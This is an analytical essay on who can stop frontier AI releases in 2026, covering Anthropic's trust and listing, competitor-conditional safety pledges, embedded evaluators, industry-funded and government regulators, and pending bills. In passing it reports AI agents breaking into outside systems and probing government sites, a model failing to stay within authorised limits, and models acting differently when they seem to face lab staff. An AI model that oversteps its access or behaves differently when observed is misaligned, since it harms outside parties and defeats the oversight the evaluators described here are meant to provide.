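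In Lohmann's model, a government can overrule its central bank, but only at a loss to itself. Similarly, a trust that shareholders can overrule can still be useful if overruling it is hard enough. A supermajority is hard to assemble when thousands of shareholders disagree, and easy when a few allies hold most of the votes. In early October 2026, outsiders could not tell which case applied to Anthropic, because the company had not published the trust agreement. loops found no provision in the company's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders overrule the trust, and inferred that any such provision must be in the unpublished agreement.

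Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing for a share listing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Founders and employees may well care more about safety than outside investors do, and many of them joined Anthropic for that reason. But at OpenAI in 2023, employees with equity reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, a similar group at Anthropic would have a legal power to overrule the trust and wouldn't need to threaten to leave.

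### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It expected to raise about $117 billion, after fees, from the offering and a concurrent private sale. The buyers received very little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single "Class F" share with 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. That vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside holders, own stock without a general vote.

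Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its structure may lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Shareholders who read this would find it harder to complain later about a delayed model. The structure also makes it difficult for shareholders to remove directors or for another company to take Anthropic over, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports. Anthropic is therefore well protected from the pressure most listed companies face at their annual meetings.

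OpenAI's board wasn't defeated at an annual meeting, though. Anthropic has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Its suppliers' contracts cover when it may draw financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Zinner rightly cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But Anthropic must make these payments whether or not a model is on sale, and the trustees' lack of a financial stake does not reduce them.

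The balance of control will change as the founders leave. If the continuing founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, then under the filing its votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, which would return some power to the public. Once most of the founders have left and the share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Staggered terms would slow any attempt to replace the directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that stage, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

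Anthropic's existing safety arrangements also depend on a few people. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They have useful experience of regulated industry and government, but they would need the company's staff to explain what a test of a frontier model had found.

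Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call Anthropic's trust innovative but say it works in "near-total opacity". The trustees do make some public comment, at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). But there is no publicly known case in which they opposed the managers on a release or a training run, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have quietly prevented bad decisions or have never tried.

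### Pledges that depend on competitors

Laboratories have also tried to bind themselves with published safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to train them exceeded its ability to keep them safe. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

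The October 2024 version widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the risk the world already faced. If it did so, it would admit how high the overall risk was and urge the US government to act.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company instead promised to publish safety plans and reports on its models' risks. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said in an interview that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while competitors pressed ahead.

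Other companies had already written competitors into their policies:

- In the clause on rivals' releases in its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 says that adopting its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The company's reason was that some safeguards do little for society unless every developer uses them.
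- Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A model that adds nothing to what a rival's product already allows may therefore fall below the threshold.

The reasoning behind these clauses is reasonable up to a point, because one laboratory's restraint protects few people if a rival releases anyway. But if every laboratory has such a clause, then once the least careful one releases, all the others can relax their standards, and none is bound to be more careful than it was. None of the companies offers to wait in exchange for a rival's binding promise.

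If all the laboratories adopted Anthropic's condition about its lead, at most one would be bound to pause at any time. None would be bound when several were nearly level, which is when managers are most tempted to cut corners.

Kydland and Prescott would probably not have been surprised by the revision. A promise to stop even if competitors did not was attractive in 2023, when Anthropic was small and the models that would test it were years away. By 2026 the company expected to lose a great deal by keeping it. Changing the policy openly was more honest than leaving in place a promise its managers did not intend to honour, and it gave legislators better information about what a company will do without regulation. But the change also showed that the pledge bound Anthropic only as long as the company chose.

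Under the earlier versions, Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the trust, so the trustees had no veto. The revision came in the same month that the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors. The trustees may have agreed with it, since stopping alone can be a poor policy even for someone who cares only about safety. Anthropic takes a similar view in its later share filing. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

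### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence that a laboratory can stop while its rivals continue comes from August and September 2026. By then, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems during training or testing. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in a kind of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's own *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises.

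OpenAI went further in September, after another agent got past its restrictions. It said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, Associated Press, 2026). A few days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in testing.

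Because of these decisions, OpenAI lost weeks of training on its best models and gave up a planned product while other companies were still selling theirs. Neither company has published a figure for the loss, but it was limited. Mowshowitz recorded that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the day of Anthropic's listing, so customers waited at most several weeks beyond October for a new flagship model.

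Both companies presented the pauses as their own decisions, and the people who stopped the training could also decide when to restart it. OpenAI's safety committee may have pressed for the pauses in private, and both companies knew legislators were watching. But there is no public sign that the committee, Anthropic's trust or a government agency ordered any of the pauses.

The danger in these cases also fell largely on the companies themselves. A laboratory whose agents attack outsiders may face lawsuits and lose customers, and it can't be sure of controlling its own systems. A company will hold back a model that is dangerous enough to itself, whatever its rivals do, and the pauses fit that pattern fairly well. GPT-6.1 Astra is the stronger example because OpenAI gave up a release, but a model that ignores its instructions is also a bad product.

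Laboratory A's power-grid model would be a harder test, because it works well for paying customers, is dangerous mainly to other people, and a rival is two months behind. The pauses make it more plausible that A's managers would choose to wait, but they are much weaker evidence that a board or trust could make unwilling managers wait.

### Protecting the people who run the tests

A board can refuse a model only if somebody tells it what the model can do. OpenAI's board was meant to be a check on the chief executive, but it relied on people he had chosen for this information. According to Caputo, writing in October 2024, the Preparedness Team tested models and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to the company's leadership and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and the membership rotated every year.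 If the team found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

Caputo's proposed remedy would give these teams protections modeled on the Fed's. Just as important, the teams would report directly to the board instead of through the chief executive. With that change, Toner and her colleagues might have understood better what OpenAI was doing before they felt driven to dismiss Altman. Caputo accepts that protected teams would slow decisions and take resources from other work.

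Safety staff have tended to leave when they lost arguments. Caputo reports that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left after the board was replaced. Jan Leike, who had led some of that work, said in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. Protection against dismissal does not help someone who resigns because nobody listens, but it would help an employee who wanted to stay and report an unwelcome result, which is probably the more common situation.

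Caputo's teams would also need a board willing to act on what they reported. He concedes that the events of 2023 suggest even a body able to override the chief executive might not be enough. His proposal makes it harder for managers to hide a danger from the board, but the directors would still face the same pressure from employees, investors and competitors when deciding how to respond.

### A company that obeys its own tribunal

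Meta has accepted binding orders from a body it created. It launched the Oversight Board in 2019, after several crises, to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow the board's rulings to restore or remove a post. It must also respond to the board's policy recommendations, but need not adopt them.

Yoshino and Lemos, both board members, report that the board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about three-quarters of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos suggest that AI companies create similar bodies, with funding the company cannot withdraw, members who serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause, and published reasons for each decision. Publishing reasons would be a clear improvement on both OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's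 trust, because outsiders could see when the body had refused something and whether the company had complied.

Meta's obedience is less impressive because restoring one post costs it almost nothing and gives no competitor an advantage. A company might obey hundreds of such orders and still resist one that kept its main product off the market for three months. Meta's record does show that a company can make a body's decisions binding and keep its word for years when complying costs little.

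Meta gave its Oversight Board binding power over individual posts but kept control of the expensive decisions about policies that applied to billions of them. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, and asked it to assess their effect on human rights, but the board could only make recommendations. An order to hold back a frontier model would be much more like those policy decisions than a ruling on a post.

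## Could outside evaluators or an industry-funded body hold a veto?

An outside body can hardly veto a frontier model it has never examined. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Amodei and Altman, both promised to give outsiders much more access. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, urged the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators to verify that companies had done so. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei offered evaluators about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Altman pledged "employee-like access" for evaluators at OpenAI the same day.

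### What the evaluators may see and say

In October, Anthropic named a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as its first embedded evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it has no veto over METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less access, and those in Anthropic's lowest tier need its approval to publish anything.

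OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI's terms are narrower and vary by evaluator.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems and safety practices | No model architecture; Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
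| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI pre-approves staff contacts and can request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

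Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four partners can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

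The evaluators are fairly open about these limits. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's and promises to publish which requests for more access OpenAI declined. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats the right to explain its working conditions publicly as essential. Apollo may already have used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quoted Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

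Even so, the new arrangements are better than the earlier ones. After the Hugging Face incident, outside investigators got six days on site in total and relied heavily on AI agents to read the evidence, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. Apollo now has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has six weeks.

Outside evaluators seem to depend more on a laboratory's consent than on its money, so those who want to be invited back have some reason to avoid offending it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which provides only computing, devices and desks, and METR has generally taken free access and computing credits from laboratories but no fees. However, OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether they get more access. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, but the details are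 not settled.

Working alongside the staff may also make evaluators reluctant to criticise them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who join the Friday drinks find it harder to criticise people who have become almost friends. But he thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them out of the building would not help.

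Models may behave differently in front of an evaluator. Transluce found in August that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to answer more cautiously when the user seems to be an AI laboratory employee. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator using a laboratory's internal systems could easily look like an employee.

As the parties describe them, none of these arrangements lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Information alone could still help, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model two firms can keep to a safe pace if each quickly discovers when the other speeds up. But Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Laboratory A's evaluators were under the same rule, Laboratory B would learn little from them about A's power-grid model until A released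 it.

### What would turn an evaluator into a supervisor?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an evaluator needs outside funding, an escalation path and the power to halt before it can control anything. They consider an evaluator with only a desk and a right to publish to be an auditor. They take these requirements from bank supervision, which Anthropic had itself cited as a model. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it, and the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, then freeze a product or block a dividend.

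Their supervisor would first take a concern to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to its board, and then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. If each limit were one week, and A's managers and then its board did nothing about the power-grid model, the case would reach the independent body after two weeks. The person with the power to halt would not report to A's chief executive, so A could not dismiss that person. The contract would also have to specify what evidence justifies a stop and how long it lasts, and give A the right to a fast appeal.

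Transluce's pilot already has parts of this. Disputes over access or redactions can go to OpenAI's executives and then to its Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. The committee can halt a release, and it will receive the full unredacted report, including what Transluce may not publish about internal models. This partly solves Caputo's problem of directors who hear about risks only from the chief executive's own appointees. But Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests, not recommending whether to release a particular model, and nothing obliges the committee to answer the report within a fixed time.

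Outside funding, an escalation path and a power to halt all seem useful, but a body with all three can still fail. The paper gives the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which had broad powers and had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed in 2023. OpenAI's old board used its strongest power that same year but lost because the staff could leave. A supervisor therefore also needs the company to lose more by defying an order than by obeying it.

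An outside veto is hard to arrange by contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a laboratory facing an order that put years of work at stake could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another jurisdiction. They point out that American banks accepted private supervision before the country had a central bank. The New York clearing house, an association through which banks settled payments with one another, examined its members when rumours spread, and suspended or expelled those that failed. A bank presumably feared expulsion because it needed the other banks to accept its payments, whereas AI laboratories don't depend on one another in a similar way.

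The paper's remedy is for investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to deal only with supervised laboratories. A cloud provider could enforce this by refusing service, because a laboratory cannot train or sell a model without computers. But some of the largest cloud providers, such as Amazon and Google, also own shares in Anthropic, so they would lose money by enforcing an order against Anthropic.

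Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the powers over training and release to take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed. This conditional commitment would protect A from waiting alone, but the number is hard to choose. If every laboratory has to sign, any one of them can prevent the scheme from starting. If four out of five are enough, the fifth may do best by staying out and taking the others' customers.

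The paper proposes only that laboratories publish who holds each power and how long they take to build and check their models, and it leaves the contract for later. According to the paper, lasting oversight will probably need a statute. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

A statute could stop laboratories from withdrawing from oversight while leaving much of the work in private hands. American stockbrokers, for example, must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation. The industry funds FINRA, which sets and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

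The idea of a FINRA for AI spread quickly in 2026. Thomas (2026) says he first proposed it in April, and his *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* sets out a detailed design. Google adopted the structure in June under the name FARO, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his own plan in July. A standards body with a mostly independent board would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. According to TechCentral, laboratories would voluntarily share models "up to 30 days before release", and once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market.

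The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a similar regulator reporting to the SEC. President Trump had not yet reviewed the draft, and it was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what it would test.

Hassabis's voluntary body would have no veto, because Laboratory A could wait out the thirty days and release the model, or never submit it. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, as saying that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". If passing later became compulsory, the plan would become a licensing regime, and the delay could exceed thirty days, because a model that failed would stay off the American market until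 it passed. Laboratory A could still use the model internally, a gap Thomas would close by requiring models for internal use to pass safety evaluations too.

### Who controls the board?

Thomas argues that being private would protect the body from the president. In June, the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies, so a new federal commission could offer its members little job security. Presidents have no such power over the directors of a private nonprofit. In Thomas's design, the directors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

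Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, as they do at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. But a new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. On a board with ten independent governors and eight from industry, four industry governors could block any candidate. Thomas sensibly wants people whom the industry respects, but someone known for refusing to approve models might never get a seat.

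The government agency above the board is a bigger problem. It would approve the body's rules and budget, could veto new governors, and would hear appeals. If the body refused A's model, A could ask the agency to overrule the board, and the president can dismiss the agency's officials although he cannot dismiss the board. Congress could not simply remove this override, because American constitutional law does not let a private body's rules take effect without government approval. Thomas also expects exclusive private enforcement to raise constitutional problems. The statute could require the agency to explain its decisions and let courts review them, which would make an override slower and more public.

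The private board would therefore protect a refusal best when the president had no strong view about it. If a rival country were close behind, A would be appealing to a government that also wanted the release. A new body would also leave in place the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Fable 5. TechCentral notes that a determined administration could still act outside the agreed process.

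### Who pays, and who wants the rules enforced?

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy and published by the Council on Foreign Relations, compares industry-funded evaluators to credit-rating agencies, whose reputation suffered in the 2008 financial crisis partly because bond issuers paid for their own ratings. It proposes splitting the work among separately funded organisations. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment but would not fund the people who define what "safe" means. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the tests.

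Thomas instead proposes a charge on companies that supply computing power, with upper and lower limits set by law. The suppliers would pass it on to all their customers, so no single laboratory could threaten to stop paying. The charge would have to raise substantial money because good AI engineers earn roughly $1 million a year by Thomas's estimate, far above a normal civil service salary.

Nguyen and colleagues also want every funding agreement to guarantee access to models, including those used internally, so that a company could not keep up its funding while quietly withdrawing access. They worry less about which institution is chosen than about whether anyone can measure what it needs to know. Models change after testing, and testers often fail to report the uncertainty in their results. They would rather certify a company's continuous monitoring than a model as it was on one day. This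 approach is probably more honest, but a refusal based on it would be harder to defend in court than one based on a failed test with a pass mark.

Thomas is optimistic about enforcement because members would want the body to scrutinise their rivals. But members' representatives would have a say in reviews of each other's models, and a few large members meeting year after year might agree to go easy on one another. Thomas would let the supervising agency enforce the rules directly and punish the private body for neglecting them, so such an agreement would work only if the government went along with it.

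The statute would also have to exempt safety cooperation from competition law, since an agreement among companies to delay their products can look like a cartel. Until Congress passes such a law, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary body with the same protection, and the government could buy AI only from companies that met the body's standards. That would give the body some force, though a company could still decide that an early release was worth more than a government contract.

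### Letting private regulators compete

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one, whereas a stockbroker can't leave FINRA for a more lenient competitor. Competition would give the private regulators a reason to invent better and cheaper methods of oversight, while the government checked their results and could revoke their licences. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a United Nations scientific panel listed such markets among its options after the Hugging Face incident.

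Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A laboratory that met the standards of a government-authorised private body would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, was similar. The state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year.

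A certificate of this kind is not a veto, because Laboratory A could release its model without one and accept the legal risk. How much that risk would deter A depends on what a court would make it pay if criminals used the model to attack a power grid. If courts probably wouldn't hold A responsible for the criminals' actions, protection from such lawsuits is worth little to it. If the damages would exceed everything A owns, the excess would not deter A further, because A cannot lose more than it has.

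Under Hadfield and Clark's compulsory version, A would need a regulator's approval, but it could look for a regulator likely to approve its model. Suppose a private regulator earns the same profit from each client and will lose A if it refuses A's model. If it approves the model, it keeps A, but the government might discover its leniency and revoke its licence, and it would then lose every client. With ten clients, refusing is more profitable only if the chance of losing the licence is above 10 per cent. With two clients, the threshold is 50 per cent. If A is the only client, approving is more profitable even if the government is almost certain to find out. Only a few companies train frontier models, so most regulators would have very few clients.

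The government would also struggle to notice leniency. Hadfield and Clark's approach works best when outcomes are frequent enough to be counted, as with car accidents. AI disasters would probably be too rare for that.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies government incentives for private regulators, using a model in which companies and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies are most successful. Paying regulators only for catching unsafe companies worked badly in the model. Companies learned to behave when regulators were watching closely, which left the regulators with little to catch and little reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. That would make a regulator's income depend less on pleasing the company it regulates,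 but the government would still have to find the mistakes.

Competition among regulators therefore seems likely to lower standards for rare disasters, although it might improve oversight of common and visible harms. The government could limit this decline by assigning each laboratory a regulator instead of letting it choose, or by making one regulator's refusal binding on the others. Either rule would remove much of the competition that was supposed to make the scheme better than an ordinary regulator.

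### The accord that the companies signed

The companies have so far signed something weaker than most of these proposals. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to check compliance. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Gizmodo reported that in October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

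On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some dates, according to CNA:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for these controls. It "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

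The White House announced no penalty for missing either date. It could embarrass a company that missed one, or stop buying from that company, but the accord does not commit it to do either. A regulator might also try to treat a broken public promise as deception, but would probably have to show that the promise misled customers or investors. A company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor even if the auditor saw very little, because the announced terms set no minimum level of access.

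ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI already says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but worries that the company is measuring itself against the accord instead of Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access. If Laboratory A signed the accord, it could appoint an auditor in December, receive a report in January that its power-grid model was dangerous, and release the model in February without breaking any of the announced terms.

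## Would a government regulator with power to block releases be independent?

A government can stop a release that no evaluator's contract or voluntary accord could prevent. The export control order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came in a letter to Amodei from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on Friday 12 June 2026. Rasser notes that the licence requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

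The letter followed about 24 hours of hurried contacts. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Bessent. Amazon builds its own AI models and owns part of Anthropic. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked the researchers' claim, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. In March, after Anthropic tried to restrict some uses of its models, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk, and a senior official had publicly called Amodei a liar. Rasser's argument doesn't depend on the order having been retaliation, but a department that publishes no evidence can't easily show that it wasn't.

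The legal basis was also shaky. The department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers someone who only sends requests to a model on American computers, because the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance.

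No other authority has refused a frontier laboratory so firmly, and Anthropic obeyed without a court order. But the government had published no standard for the models to meet and no route of appeal. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted. Fable 5 returned with new safeguards, so the ban may have done some good. But it is little evidence of whether a regulator could withstand pressure, because officials could impose or lift the ban without a written finding.

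### Review under Executive Order 14409

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, to design a review of frontier models before release. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing, which it could hardly have imposed anyway. As De Mooy explains, an executive order cannot create new duties or penalties unless a statute already allows them.

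Officials test a model against classified benchmarks, and the NSA's director decides which models the review covers. De Mooy found in August that nobody had defined when the government's thirty days of access start, what justifies extending them or what happens when they end. The government had approved about 100 organisations for access to restricted models but had not published its criteria. It had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its testing office, to stop publishing assessments. Five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

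De Mooy suspects that companies take part because resisting would hurt them more than complying. Hyperdimensional and the Cato Institute both see the result as effectively licensing. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal rules from the policy group ARI, describes the administration as regularly preventing releases.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of cyberattack skills could help attackers. But for decades the government has published thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the thresholds De Mooy wants for AI without revealing the tests. Reviewers who work in secret also can't build the reputation that a central bank gains from its public decisions.

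Senator Warner's proposed Secure AI Act would make this access compulsory. Companies would have to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before releasing it, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Other proposals go further and specify who may block a release.

### What the laboratories and Congress propose

The two leading laboratories disagree about whether the government should have a veto. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a compulsory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response but would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

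Eight days later, Amodei called for a power to block or reverse releases, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (Turan, 2026). The draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October is considerably narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would allow a model to be blocked only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a developer's loss of control over its model. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge.

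An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the framework the company published in June. That may be true of its testing and disclosure rules, but the bill and the framework treat releases very differently. An airliner can't carry passengers until the regulator has certified it, whereas a model under the draft bill could go on sale unless the government won a court case.

The table compares these plans with the main bills in Congress. The FRONTIER row follows the July 2026 version, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The last row relies on Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A dash marks a term missing from that row's published source.

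| Proposal | Who decides? | What triggers a block? | If nobody acts in time | Appeal | Can the president dismiss the decider? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, after a CAISI evaluation | Nothing | Developer may release | Not needed | No | Once CAISI has the capacity |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Imminent risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Model stays available | – | Not the judge, but he can dismiss the secretary who must ask | – |
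| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Similar, with a longer list of dangers | Order expires after 45 or 90 days | Hearing, then federal courts | Yes | Main rules due within 180 days |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Every covered release needs approval | No release without approval | – | Yes, at least the secretary above it | – |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger | – | – | Yes | Emergency orders almost at once, most rules after 18 months |
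| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | A reported incident | – | – | Yes, its secretary | Rules due after 90 days |

Laboratory A's power-grid model needs three more months of work on its safeguards. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could report the danger, but Laboratory A could still release the model. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to decide whether an attack was imminent even though no one had tried one yet. Under MONITOR, Laboratory A could not release the model until the regulator approved it.

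The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover a model before its release. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill applies only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has earned nothing, so it would not meet the revenue threshold. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it.

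FRONTIER would let the secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, when A would still have half of its work on safeguards to do. A final order would add another 90 days, enough to finish that work, but would require a written finding. The secretary could renew the final order only by making a new finding, and would have to lift it once A met its conditions.

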